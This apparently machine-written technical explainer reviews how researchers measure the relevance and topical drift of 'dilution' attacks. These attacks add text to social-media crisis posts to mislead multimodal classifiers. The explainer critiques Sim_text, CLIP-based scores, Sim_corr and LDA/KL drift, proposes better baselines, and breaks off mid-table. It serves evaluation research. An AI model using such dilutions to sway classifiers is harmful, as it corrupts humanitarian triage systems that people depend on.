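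Crisis posts have a milder form of the same problem. The photo keywords for the Puerto Rico post were "man", "shirt", "hill", "roof" and "building", none of which relates to the post's subject, children missing school. Keywords ensure that the added text shares words with the post's text and photo, but not that it addresses the post's subject.

### What newer language models changed

XMD needed separate programs to find keywords and objects, and a language model trained on each kind of post. By 2025 and 2026, general-purpose models could take a photo and text together and follow instructions in ordinary language. Such a model can often recognise that a photo illustrates a rumour or an insult, and write a fluent sentence about that instead of listing objects. This makes it much easier to keep added text on the subject, and awkward phrases like "near tire" are avoidable.

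Even with a newer model, a fluent, relevant sentence may leave the classifier's answer unchanged or change the correct label. XMD's results suggest that ordinary on-topic text can produce much of the attack's effect without adversarial training, but this would need testing with newer generators.

Generated text can also help train classifiers. *Ambiguity in Crisis* (Teng, 2025) explores synthetic training data for crisis tweets, where real examples are often ambiguous and unevenly spread across the labels. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) uses a newer kind of classifier, which learns a joint representation of text and image instead of joining two separate ones. Such a model may be better at recognising that an added sentence only describes the photo, so XMD's results may not hold for it.

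## Measuring relevance to the text and the image

Verma and colleagues use three scores to measure how relevant a dilution is to its post:

| Score | What it compares | Model behind it | XMD on crisis posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim_text | Added text and original text | The text half of the attacked classifier | 0.715 |
| Sim_img | Added text and photo | CLIP | 0.232 |
| Sim_corr | Whole final text and photo | A model trained to match texts with photos | 0.985 |

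Sim_img and Sim_corr have different scales. A Sim_img of 0.232 is higher than that of most alternatives, while even a random web address has a Sim_corr of 0.967.

### Similarity to the original text

Sim_text is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original text and the added text:

Sim_text = cos(e(original), e(addition))

Here e is the embedding that the text half of the classifier produces after training on the posts. The photo is not used. For the flood post, the inputs could be "Bridge on Route 9 is down" and "A truck is stuck at the bridge."

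These are the averages for different kinds of added text:

| Added text | Crisis posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random web address | 0.467 | 0.538 |
| Keywords from the photo | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| GPT-2 | 0.562 | 0.620 |
| Text of the post with the most similar photo | 0.597 | 0.611 |
| GPT-2 after training on similar posts | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| Keywords from the text | 0.703 | 0.834 |
| XMD | 0.715 | 0.795 |

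Even a random web address scores 0.467 on the crisis posts, so the useful part of the scale starts at about 0.467 rather than zero. XMD scores 0.248 above this floor, and the trained GPT-2 scores 0.147 above it. The texts of other posts, chosen at random, would give a better floor, because a web address is an odd input for a classifier that had none in its training data.

On their own, keywords from the text score almost as high as XMD on the crisis posts and higher on the Reddit posts. XMD's additions contain those keywords by design, so much of its score may come from repeated words. The score is weak evidence of whether the words the language model filled in are relevant.

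The score is also partly circular, because the embedding comes from the model under attack. That model learned to sort posts by label, so its embeddings emphasise whatever separates the labels. Suppose they had only two numbers, one that rises with signs of infrastructure damage and one that rises with signs of other news (the values are invented):

| Text | Embedding | Sim_text with the flood post |
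|---|---|---|
| "Bridge on Route 9 is down" | (4, 1) | |
| "A gas line burst on Elm Street." | (3, 1) | 0.997 |
| "A truck is stuck at the bridge." | (1, 1) | 0.857 |

The sentence about a different incident scores higher because it has the same label as the post. The truck sentence scores lower because its embedding points away from infrastructure damage, which is also why it misleads the classifier. A strong dilution can therefore score lower than a reader would rate it.

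This bias works against XMD, so it probably doesn't explain XMD's lead over GPT-2. It does complicate the finding that a larger λ, the weight on the adversarial loss, makes dilutions less relevant. Sim_text could have fallen only because the attack worked better, but Sim_img, which comes from a separate model, fell as well.

Ramshetty and colleagues avoid the circularity by using a general-purpose sentence encoder that they did not attack. They report a similarity of 0.924 for XMAI, their method of inserting single words into captions. This score isn't comparable with XMD's 0.715, because it compares the original caption with the whole changed caption, which shares most of its words. Deleting words at random scores even higher, at 0.948.

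Comparing whole captions also makes the score insensitive to which words XMAI inserts. The score was 0.929 when XMAI chose words only for their similarity to the attribute detected in the image, and 0.922 when it chose the least similar candidates. For dilutions, a sounder measure would use a general encoder but compare the original text with only the added text.

### How CLIP compares a text with an image

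Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the texts that came with them. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Both produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions, so cosine similarity can compare an image directly with a text.

Each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine between every image and every text. That gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. Training raises the cosines of the correct pairings and lowers the others. The loss for image i is:

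−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and text j, and the sum runs over all texts in the step. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the loss, and CLIP learns it along with its other parameters. A second loss compares each text with all the images in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two.

The temperature helps explain why CLIP's scores lie close together. Radford and colleagues let the model multiply the cosines by up to 100 before comparing them. At that limit, a cosine 0.05 higher makes one text e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as another, so a true pair doesn't need a cosine near 1. Image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes as the modality gap.

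Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a measure of how well a caption fits an image:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

In the CLIPScore experiments, the cosine was never negative and generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Multiplying the values by 2.5 stretches them to a range of about 0 to 1 without changing their order. On plain descriptions of photos, CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures that needed human-written captions for comparison.

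Sim_img is the cosine similarity without CLIPScore's scaling factor of 2.5. On the CLIPScore scale, XMD's 0.232 is equivalent to 0.58, and the original crisis posts' 0.292 is equivalent to 0.73. These conversions don't account for the short phrase that Hessel and colleagues put in front of each caption.

### What raises Sim_img

On the crisis posts, XMD's additions score 0.232, while the bare names of objects in the photo score 0.194. This might suggest that phrasing matters as well as content, but comparing each set of keywords with the text that XMD wrote around it gives a different answer:

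| Text compared with the photo | Crisis posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.292 | 0.314 |
| Photo keywords alone | 0.194 | 0.204 |
| Text written around the photo keywords | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| Text keywords alone | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Both sets of keywords alone | 0.232 | 0.231 |
| Text written around both sets (XMD) | 0.232 | 0.298 |

On the crisis posts, phrasing makes almost no difference. Turning the photo keywords into tweet-like text raises the score by 0.001, and the score for both sets of keywords stays at 0.232 when they are rewritten the same way. The gain comes from the words taken from the post's text. On the Reddit posts, the written text scores higher than the bare keywords, by 0.033 for the photo keywords and 0.067 for both sets.

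Surprisingly, words from the text match the photo better than the names of the objects the detector found in it. CLIP's training may explain this, since it rewards text that distinguishes an image from thousands of others. "Rock" and "man" fit too many photos to do that. "California" is more distinctive, and people often use it with pictures of wildfires.

On the crisis posts, GPT-2 scored 0.221 without using the photo, slightly higher than two image-captioning models that wrote their text from the photo and scored 0.200 and 0.218. Either the captions were poor or Sim_img reflects things other than a correct description, such as the vocabulary of disaster news.

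### The missing baseline

A Sim_img of 0.232 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts and photos would score. Verma and colleagues give no such figure, and they leave the score for the random web address blank.

*Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) provides a baseline for another subject. Its 22,200 mismatched pairs had an average cosine of 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044. If the same figures applied to the crisis posts, the photo keywords would be only 0.4 standard deviations above the mismatched average, XMD 1.2 and the original text 2.6.

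The same figures may not apply to other data, because the construction images and descriptions resemble one another, which raises the scores of mismatched pairs. By contrast, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average score close to zero between images and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photos. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline on their own data and with their own version of CLIP.

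This is easy for dilutions. The tester scores each addition against its own photo and against photos from other posts, then subtracts the average score for the other photos from the score for its own. If the truck sentence were about floods in general, with no special connection to its photo, it would match every flood photo equally well and the difference would be close to zero.

A high score doesn't prove that a text is correct, either. In *Modest-Align* (2025), COCO images and their captions have an average similarity equivalent to a cosine of about 0.305. The captions in *FINEMATCH* (2024) contain deliberate mismatches with their images, yet their average scores are between 0.30 and 0.35.

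### What CLIP overlooks

Radford and colleagues capped CLIP's text input at 76 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and CLIP ignores the rest of a longer text. XMD's additions average 38 words with a standard deviation of about 14, so most should fit but the longest may not. The photo keywords come last, so cutting off an addition is likely to remove the part about the photo.

In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) tested the effect of CLIP's 77-token limit with pairs of long captions that differed only after the 77th token. CLIPScore never gave the correct caption the higher score, because CLIP processed the same text from both captions.

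CLIP also makes little use of word order when it compares a text with an image. "The bridge fell on a truck" and "A truck fell on the bridge" describe different accidents but would probably get similar scores. Winoground tests this weakness with sets of two images and two captions. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that the captions contain the same words in a different order, so only the order shows which caption belongs to which image.

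According to Gomes and colleagues, people match all the images and captions correctly in 85.5% of the sets, while guessing would succeed in 16.7%. Two versions of CLIPScore matched them all in only 8.5% and 9.5% of the sets. Both did better than guessing at choosing a caption for a given image, but worse than guessing at choosing an image for a given caption.

CLIP probably handles word order poorly because it seldom needs it in training. Most of the wrong texts in each training step are about something else entirely, so recognising a few words is enough to reject them. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* limits the problem to comparisons between text and image. The text embedding may contain information about word order that the comparison with the image doesn't use.

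Gomes and colleagues also note that repeating keywords can raise the scores of CLIP-based metrics without improving the match between the text and the image. A string such as "bridge truck bridge truck" could therefore get a good Sim_img score even though no user would write it.

Many social media posts contain facts that no photo can confirm. A photo of a broken bridge doesn't show that the bridge is on Route 9. Hessel and colleagues found a similar problem with news captions, where CLIPScore matched people's choice between two captions only 65% of the time. METEOR, an older measure that compares a caption with a human-written one, matched their choice 93% of the time.

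CLIPScore also tends to give literal descriptions higher scores. Hessel and colleagues paired plain captions with captions written in the voice of a particular personality. People found the personality caption more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore scored the plain one higher 80% of the time. "That was my way to work" is a natural thing to add to the flood post, but "A broken bridge over a river" would probably get a higher Sim_img.

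### Using CLIP as both target and measure

In their image-search test, Ramshetty and colleagues attack CLIP and also use it to choose XMAI's words. They then report the CLIP similarity between the changed caption and the image as evidence that the caption is still relevant:

| Captions | CLIP similarity to the image |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 |
| Words deleted at random | 0.288 |
| XMAI | 0.283 |
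| XMAI, choosing words only to lower CLIP similarity | 0.277 |
| XMAI, choosing words only to raise CLIP similarity | 0.301 |

XMAI scores lower than random deletion, which adds no information from the image. This doesn't show that XMAI's words are less relevant, because XMAI is designed to lower the score. The small size of the drop doesn't show that the words are right, either. In the search test, attack strength and relevance are both computed from the same cosine similarity.

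The score also did not reflect whether the inserted words fitted the detected attributes. It was 0.290 both when XMAI chose the candidates most similar to those attributes and when it chose the least similar.

*L-CLIPScore* (2025) describes the opposite bias. If developers train a captioning model with CLIP embeddings, CLIP will give that model's captions high scores. In both cases, the remedy is to measure relevance with a model that was not used to produce the text.

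### Correspondence with the whole post

Sim_corr measures correspondence, the probability that a photo and the whole final text belong to the same post. Verma and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate it. For each photo in the training set, they used its own text and three texts drawn at random from other posts. The model learned to distinguish the true pair from the mismatches. Its input is the image and text representations from the two halves of the fusion classifier, so it isn't independent of the model under attack. The score is the average over n test posts:

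Sim_corr = (1/n) Σ P(match | photo, original text + added text)

The final text still contains the original, so the score includes whatever in the original matched the photo. With the football sentence added, the flood post would read "Bridge on Route 9 is down. The home side won the football last night." The text still mentions the bridge shown in the photo, so the model could give a high probability even though the added sentence is unrelated to the photo.

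The results on the crisis posts show how little the score moves:

| Added text | Sim_corr |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 |
| Keywords from the text | 0.991 |
| Keywords from the photo | 0.989 |
| XMD | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 after training on crisis posts | 0.981 |
| Random web address | 0.967 |
| Text of the post with the most similar photo | 0.962 |

Adding the entire text of another post lowers the score by only 0.037. XMD scores only 0.004 higher than the trained GPT-2, even though GPT-2 didn't use the photo. Verma and colleagues averaged five runs but report no spread for these scores, so the difference could be noise. Bare keywords from either source have a higher Sim_corr than XMD, although the paper describes XMD as superior on all metrics.

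They also don't report the model's scores for mismatched test pairs. Only a quarter of the training pairs were true, so a model that had learned only this proportion would give every pair a probability of 0.25. The 0.999 for unaltered posts shows that the model recognises true pairs, but they would need to report low scores for mismatched pairs to show that it also rejects false ones.

### Why random mismatches are easy

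A text drawn at random for the bridge photo might be about a wildfire, a fundraiser or nothing humanitarian at all. The model can reject such a text without checking any details. Even a model that recognised only the five labels could reject many mismatches, because, given the label shares in the data, two randomly chosen posts have different labels about 64% of the time.

CLIPScore shows how much the choice of mismatch matters. Hessel and colleagues and Gomes and colleagues tested the same basic version of it on different kinds of wrong caption. Guessing would be right half the time:

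| Wrong caption | How often CLIPScore prefers the right one |
|---|---|
| A caption that doesn't belong to the image | 99.3% |
| The right caption with one noun phrase replaced | 87.2% |
| The right caption with two objects swapped | 61.2% |

A metric can therefore detect unrelated captions almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on subtle errors. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) likewise found that CLIPScore and two similar metrics perform poorly when captions share most of their words but differ in meaning. Dilutions resemble these harder cases because they repeat words from the post.

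Gomes and colleagues trained their metric, BEiTScore, on deliberately difficult mismatches. They had a language model rewrite correct captions into fluent but false ones, for example by changing an object, an action or a number. They also repeated or shuffled words, and used a search model to find captions that belonged to other images but looked like good matches.

The first stage of BEiTScore's training is choosing between right and wrong captions of this kind. Without this stage, accuracy on the long-caption test fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, but agreement with human ratings barely changed. A developer who checked only that agreement would have missed the drop in accuracy.

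The same approach could improve Sim_corr. For the bridge photo, the mismatched texts should include some about other damaged bridges and some about the same flood. The model should also score the added text by itself, because the original text can keep the combined score high even when the addition doesn't match the photo.

### Newer metrics

Some newer metrics process the image and text together instead of comparing separate embeddings. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the text describes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) places it among the metrics based on question answering. EXPERT uses a large image-and-text model trained to rate captions, and BEiTScore serves a similar purpose with a much smaller model.

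Gomes and colleagues compared them with CLIPScore and with Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts:

| Metric | Winoground sets matched correctly | Correct choices when the error comes after token 77 | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 9.5% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Long-CLIP | 9.3% | 69.2% | 0.4 |
| BEiTScore | 34.5% | 90.7% | 0.7 |
| VQAScore | 44.8% | 86.1% | 11.5 |
| EXPERT | 28.3% | 94.3% | 13.4 |

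Long-CLIP reduces the problem with text length but not the one with word order. The metrics that process image and text together handle both better, but all of them still score far below people on Winoground.

Soft-TIFA, one of the metrics in *LogicVal* (2026), breaks a text into questions and records the probability of the expected answer to each. For the truck sentence, the questions could be whether there is a bridge, whether there is a truck and whether the truck is stuck. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02, their ordinary average would be 0.64 and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, would be 0.26. One wrong part lowers the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average, which still reflects the correct parts.

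These metrics don't always match human judgments well. *KnowVis* (2026) tested whether AI-generated images were factually correct. Neither CLIPScore nor VQAScore correlated above 0.25 with the human labels, and CLIPScore's correlation was negative for formal science. Questions written for the specific facts worked better. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), the best metric correlated at only 0.31 with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts.

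Harmless changes can also shift the scores. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited five metrics, including CLIPScore and a judge based on GPT-5, by changing images or captions in ways that people considered equally acceptable. Moving the main object from the top left of an image to the bottom right changed scores by about 7–9%. Adding "expensive" to a caption lowered CLIPScore by about 6%, while adding "cheap" raised it by 2%. The GPT-5 judge had similar but smaller biases.

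On the crisis posts, XMD's Sim_img is about 7% higher than the trained GPT-2's, a gap of similar size. The position of objects should matter less here, since both methods add text to the same photos. Wording could matter more, because the added texts differ in style and length. But Agarwal and colleagues tested mostly short captions of single objects, and one adjective would probably have less influence in a 38-word addition.

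They propose measuring how much a score moves under harmless changes and subtracting a multiple of that movement from the score. This correction roughly halved the metrics' sensitivity to such changes. They also recommend comparing texts of equal length and reporting confidence intervals. Both would help here, since XMD adds 38 words while the captioning models add about nine.

### Judging relevance with a language model

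Most newer metrics measure whether a text is true of an image, which is a stricter requirement than relevance. An addition can be relevant to a post without describing anything in the photo. A general-purpose model can judge these properties separately if it receives the photo, the original text and the addition. For the flood post, the correct answers would be:

| Addition | About the same event? | Visible in the photo? | Contradicts the photo? |
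|---|---|---|---|
| "A truck is stuck at the bridge." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Volunteers are handing out water nearby." | Yes | No | No |
| "The bridge has no damage." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The home side won the football last night." | No | No | No |

A single similarity score would combine these answers. The mention of the volunteers could get a low Sim_img despite being relevant, while the false statement about the bridge could get a high one because it names the main object.

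Researchers already use judges of this kind for disaster images. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026) uses CLIPScore and a jury of image-and-text models to evaluate descriptions of damage in satellite pictures. The jury's criteria include correctness, completeness and relevance. One of the jurors is a variant of the model that wrote the description, so this evaluation also has the problem of circularity.

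A judge needs testing before its scores can count as evidence. *Blending Concepts* (2026), for example, repeats the whole evaluation with a judge from a different developer to see whether the rankings change, then compares both judges with human annotators.

A test for dilutions should also include additions with known faults, such as text from other posts, repeated keywords and false statements about the photo. The judge should not be part of the attack and should not be told which method produced each addition.

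## Measuring topical drift with topic models

A relevance score compares the added text with the post directly. Topical drift compares them through a fixed list of topics, so in principle two texts about the same subject can score as similar even if they share no words. Verma and colleagues measured it with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model, and KL divergence. The scores rank most of the methods plausibly, but their size probably depends on a software setting that Verma and colleagues don't report.

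### From words to a topic distribution

LDA treats a topic as a set of word probabilities. Blei, in *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, illustrates this with a genetics topic in which "gene" has a probability of 0.04 and "dna" 0.02. The model assumes that each text came about in two steps:

1. Draw a topic distribution for the text, such as 70% damage and 30% rescue.
2. For each word, draw a topic from that distribution, then draw a word from that topic.

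The software works backwards from this process, although nobody actually writes this way. Given a collection of texts, it searches for the topics and topic distributions that would make the observed words probable. Words that often occur in the same texts tend to end up in the same topic. The software doesn't name the topics, so people do so by looking at each topic's most probable words. When Blei fitted 20 topics to the *Yale Law Journal*, the most probable words included "tax" and "income" in one topic and "crime" and "jury" in another.

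To find the topics of a new text, LDA divides each word among the topics. A topic gets more of a word if the word is common in that topic and if the topic already accounts for much of the text. In the flood post "Bridge on Route 9 is down", for example, "down" might have a probability of 0.004 in a damage topic and 0.006 in a sport topic, where a team can be a goal down (these numbers are invented). If the post so far looks 80% damage and 20% sport, multiplying each probability by its topic's share gives 0.0032 and 0.0012, so about 73% of the word goes to damage. LDA does this for every word, recalculates the shares, and repeats until they settle.

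Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, add a small number α, called the prior, to each topic's word count. With the same prior for every topic, the share of topic i in a text is:

shareᵢ = (α + nᵢ) / (Kα + N)

Here nᵢ is the number of words assigned to topic i, K is the number of topics and N is the number of words in the text. Suppose there are 20 topics, each with a prior of 0.05, and a 12-word post has nine words on damage and three on rescue. Damage gets 9.05/13, or 0.70, and rescue gets 3.05/13, or 0.23. Each of the other 18 topics gets 0.05/13, or about 0.004, although the post has no words about them.

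### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence compares two topic distributions:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the dilution study, P is the topic distribution of the added text and Q is that of the original text. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no fixed upper limit.

The table works through two additions to the flood post, with three topics and invented shares:

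| Topic | Original (q) | Truck sentence (p) | p ln(p/q) | Football sentence (p) | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.094 | 0.05 | −0.145 |
| Transport | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.094 | 0.05 | −0.024 |
| Sport | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.90 | 3.426 |
| Total | | | 0.05 | | 3.26 |

Almost all of the football sentence's score comes from one topic, which makes up 90% of the addition but only 2% of the post.

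Swapping P and Q changes the result. For the football sentence, the divergence of the original from the addition is 2.56 instead of 3.26. The direction that Verma and colleagues use gives a high score to an addition that brings in a topic the post lacks, while the reverse does so when the addition leaves out a topic the post has.

Suppose a post is 49% about damage, 49% about rescue and 2% about sport, and the addition is 96% about damage and 2% about each of the others. The study's direction gives 0.58 and the reverse gives 1.24. If the two texts are swapped, so that the addition introduces rescue to a post about damage, the study's direction gives 1.24 and the reverse gives 0.58. The study's direction suits dilutions better, since an added sentence doesn't have to cover every topic in the post but should not change the subject.

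Measuring drift with a topic model has a drawback for cross-modal dilutions, because the model uses only text. If a post's photo shows a truck but its text doesn't mention vehicles, an added sentence about the truck counts as drift, however well it fits the photo.

### The scores for dilutions

Verma and colleagues trained an LDA model with 20 topics on the training posts of each dataset and averaged the KL divergence over the test posts. Lower scores mean less drift:

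| Added text | Average words added (crisis posts) | Drift, crisis posts | Drift, Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the text | 3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Keywords from the photo | 3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Both sets of keywords | 6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| XMD | 38 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-2 after training on similar posts | 23 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-2 | 21 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Text of the post with the most similar photo | 12 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
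| Image captions (two models) | 9 | 10.7 and 11.4 | 14.6 and 13.4 |

XMD drifts less than the other methods that generate text. It drifts 25% less than the trained GPT-2 on the crisis posts but only 9% less on the Reddit posts. Verma and colleagues also write that XMD's dilutions are more topically coherent than all the baselines, but in their own results all three kinds of bare keywords have lower drift scores than XMD on both datasets.

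Keywords from the post's text reduce XMD's drift. When XMD generated text around photo keywords alone, its drift on the crisis posts was 9.2, worse than the trained GPT-2's. Adversarial training barely changed the score, raising it to 9.3. Adding the text keywords lowered it to 6.1.

Writing around keywords seems to increase drift. Bare photo keywords score 4.4, and the text XMD writes around them scores 9.2. With both sets of keywords, the increase is smaller, from 4.6 to 6.1. Some of the increase may come from words the language model adds, such as "damaged" in the post about children missing school. But these comparisons are also between a few words and nearly 40, and length alone affects the score.

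### What a score of 6.1 means

A 12-word post can't produce a drift of 6.1 under ordinary settings. KL divergence is highest when the addition is entirely about the topic with the smallest share, q, of the post, and it then equals ln(1/q). With 20 topics and a prior of 0.05, the smallest share is 0.05/13, so the limit is ln(260), or about 5.6. The study doesn't report this limit, which is calculated from LDA's formula.

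The average crisis post has 12 words. Most software also removes very common words such as "is" and "on", which lowers the limit to 4.9 if only six words remain. XMD's average is 6.1 and one captioning model's is 11.4, both above this limit. With a prior of 0.05, the average post would need about 4,700 words for an average of 11.4 to be possible. Base-2 logarithms would raise the limit for a 12-word post only to 8.0.

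The most likely explanation is that the software dropped the small shares and someone then replaced them with a tiny number. KL divergence needs such a number, called a floor, because the result is infinite if a topic has a share of zero in the post but not in the addition. For example, Gensim, a common software library for topic models, leaves out every topic with a share below 0.01 by default. A comment in the source code of Topik, a package that uses Gensim, warns that these shares will be missing from the results. Gensim's default prior for 20 topics is 0.05, so in any post with more than four counted words, this cutoff would remove every topic that has no words in the post.

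In *Document minimum_probability=0.0 in LDA*, a discussion of the smallest topic share Gensim can return, one of its developers argued that a share of 0.00000001 is as good as zero and that something is wrong with any procedure that depends on the difference. KL divergence does depend on it, since its upper limit is 18.4 with a floor of 0.00000001 and 23.0 with a floor a hundred times smaller.

The floor can also change which of two additions has the higher score. The table takes a 12-word post about one topic and assumes 20 topics with a prior of 0.05:

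| Addition | KL with the shares LDA calculates | KL if 0.00000001 replaces shares below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words, all on the post's topic | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 38 words, all on the post's topic | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 38 words, a tenth of them on another topic | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 38 words, all on another topic | 5.4 | 17.9 |

The three on-topic keywords score lower than the partly off-topic addition in the first column but higher in the second. The order reverses because the keyword text is so short. In a three-word text, the prior gives each unused topic a share of 0.0125, just enough to pass the cut-off. In the post, the same topics fall below the cut-off and get the floor instead, so the formula treats the keywords as if they had introduced 19 new topics.

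If the study handled small shares in this way, much of the 2.0 for keywords from the text could come from their shortness, and XMD would be even further behind them than it appears. With the shares that LDA calculates, shortness would instead lower the score for off-topic text. Three words on another topic would score 4.2, compared with 5.4 for 38 words. Verma and colleagues adjusted the length of the additions when they compared F1 scores, but not when they compared drift.

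A much smaller prior could also explain the high averages. In *estimating hyperparameters*, a mailing-list discussion, a Gensim developer reports that the prior kept shrinking and never seemed to settle when the software learned it from the texts. An average of 11.4 in 12-word posts would require a prior of at most 0.00013, nearly 400 times smaller than the default. Verma and colleagues don't name their software or report their prior, and their project page mentions no code for scoring topics.

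So the meaning of a drift of 6.1 depends on the floor. If the floor was 0.00000001, about 37% of the addition's content would be on topics missing from the post. If the floor was a hundred times smaller, about 29% would be. The scores can support a ranking of methods that add similar amounts of text, but they can't show that XMD's drift is low.

### Why LDA struggles with short posts

Even with the right settings, a tweet gives LDA little data. LDA learns topics from words that occur together, and *Short Text Topic Modeling Techniques, Applications, and Performance* (Qiang, Qian and colleagues, 2019) explains that short texts contain too few such pairs. The 5,263 crisis posts used for training contain roughly 64,000 words, or about 3,200 for each of the 20 topics. In a new 12-word post, assigning one word to a different topic shifts about 8% of the post's topic distribution.

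Names make this worse because LDA treats each word separately and can assign the words of one name to different topics. In a news article that Blei and colleagues analysed, it spread "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" over several topics. "Hurricane Irma" or "Route 9" could also be split, and in a short post such a name might be a quarter of the text.

The topics also depend on the random numbers that the software starts from. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole*, a study of how QAnon radicalisation harms relationships, provides a direct test. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) sorted 12,747 posts into 50 topics three times with each of three methods and measured how well the runs agreed. On its scale, 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance:

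| Method | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| BERTopic, which groups texts by their embeddings | 0.87 |
| A method based on a large language model | 0.53 |
| LDA | 0.14 |

Two LDA runs on the same posts therefore grouped them in largely different ways. An average over 955 test posts should be steadier than the grouping of individual posts, and 20 topics may be more stable than 50. Still, the difference between 6.1 and 8.2 would be more convincing if Verma and colleagues had retrained the topic model several times and reported the spread. They don't say whether they retrained LDA for each of their five runs.

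They report that the ranking of methods stayed the same with 5, 10 or 15 topics. This matters because *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) describes LDA as sensitive to both the number of topics and the priors. They chose 20 topics using a coherence score, which generally measures whether a topic's leading words tend to occur together. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) found that NPMI, the most common score of this kind, had essentially no correlation with human judgements of topics (−0.18 to 0.01).

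LDA can match newer topic models on longer texts, despite its age. Hoyle and colleagues showed people seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, asked them to name the category, and then had them rate how well other documents fitted it. On Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, LDA's estimates of how much of each document belonged to the topic agreed with these ratings at least as well as the estimates from two newer models, one of them BERTopic. These texts are much longer than tweets, so LDA had more words per document to use.

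Results on short posts are mixed. *Document Topic Alignment Metrics for Evaluating Topic Models* (Xin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on posts from X about Covid, mpox and an antibiotic for preventing infections. It embedded each post and the 15 leading words of its assigned topic, then measured the cosine similarity between the two. With five topics, LDA scored close to BERTopic on the Covid posts (0.365 against 0.385) and the antibiotic posts (0.464 against 0.466), but well below it on the mpox posts (0.381 against 0.540). BERTopic may have an advantage on this measure because it also relies on sentence embeddings.

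On the Covid posts, the topic LDA assigned to a post was, on average, slightly less similar to the post than the best alternative was. The other four models showed the same pattern, so wrong assignments on short posts are not limited to LDA. Xin and colleagues also warn that a model can produce sensible topics and still assign posts to the wrong ones, which a coherence score cannot detect.

Drift is also harder to measure when the added text is about a subject the training posts don't cover. If few of the crisis posts mention sport, the model has no sport topic for the football sentence. It ignores words that weren't in its training data and assigns the rest, such as "home" and "night", to topics about disasters. Hoyle and colleagues saw LDA assign documents entirely to one topic simply because no other topic fitted better. An off-topic sentence could therefore be assigned to the post's own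 topic and get a low drift score.

If the model recognises none of the words in an addition, LDA gives all 20 topics the same share. The drift from a 12-word post about one topic is then 2.3, less than half the score of a long, clear sentence about another topic. The measure therefore needs a separate check that the model recognised enough of the words.

### A baseline from the post itself

A drift score would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline score for text that is certainly on topic. One way to get this baseline is to split each post in two and measure the drift between the halves. Both halves come from the same writer and concern the same event, so any drift between them is either normal variation or noise from the topic model. Verma and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

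Their keywords from the text are a rough substitute. These words come from the post itself, so they can hardly be off topic, yet they score 2.0 on the crisis posts and 3.1 on the Reddit posts. The text of the post with the most similar photo can mark the other end of the scale, since it is genuine but usually about something else. XMD scores about halfway between the two on the crisis posts, and about two thirds of the way from the keywords to the other post's text on the Reddit posts.

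Both reference points have weaknesses. The keywords are much shorter than XMD's additions, and posts with similar photos may concern the same disaster. Splitting a 12-word post leaves six words in each half, so the halves' topic distributions would be noisier than those of full posts. A tester could reduce this problem by using longer posts, or two posts by the same person about the same event, and by cutting the dilutions to the same length. Randomly paired posts, also cut to that length, would give the upper reference point.

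### Other ways to measure drift

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the problem with the floor. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2, and takes the mean of the results:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

If either text contains a topic, the average contains it too, so the formula never divides by zero. The result is the same whichever text comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In the earlier case of a 12-word post and 38 words on another topic, replacing the small shares with 0.00000001 raises KL divergence from 5.4 to 17.9, but Jensen–Shannon divergence only from 0.65 to 0.66.

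The cosine similarity of the two topic distributions also works without a floor. The table compares the measures on the truck and football sentences, using the same three-topic shares as before:

| Measure | Truck sentence | Football sentence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
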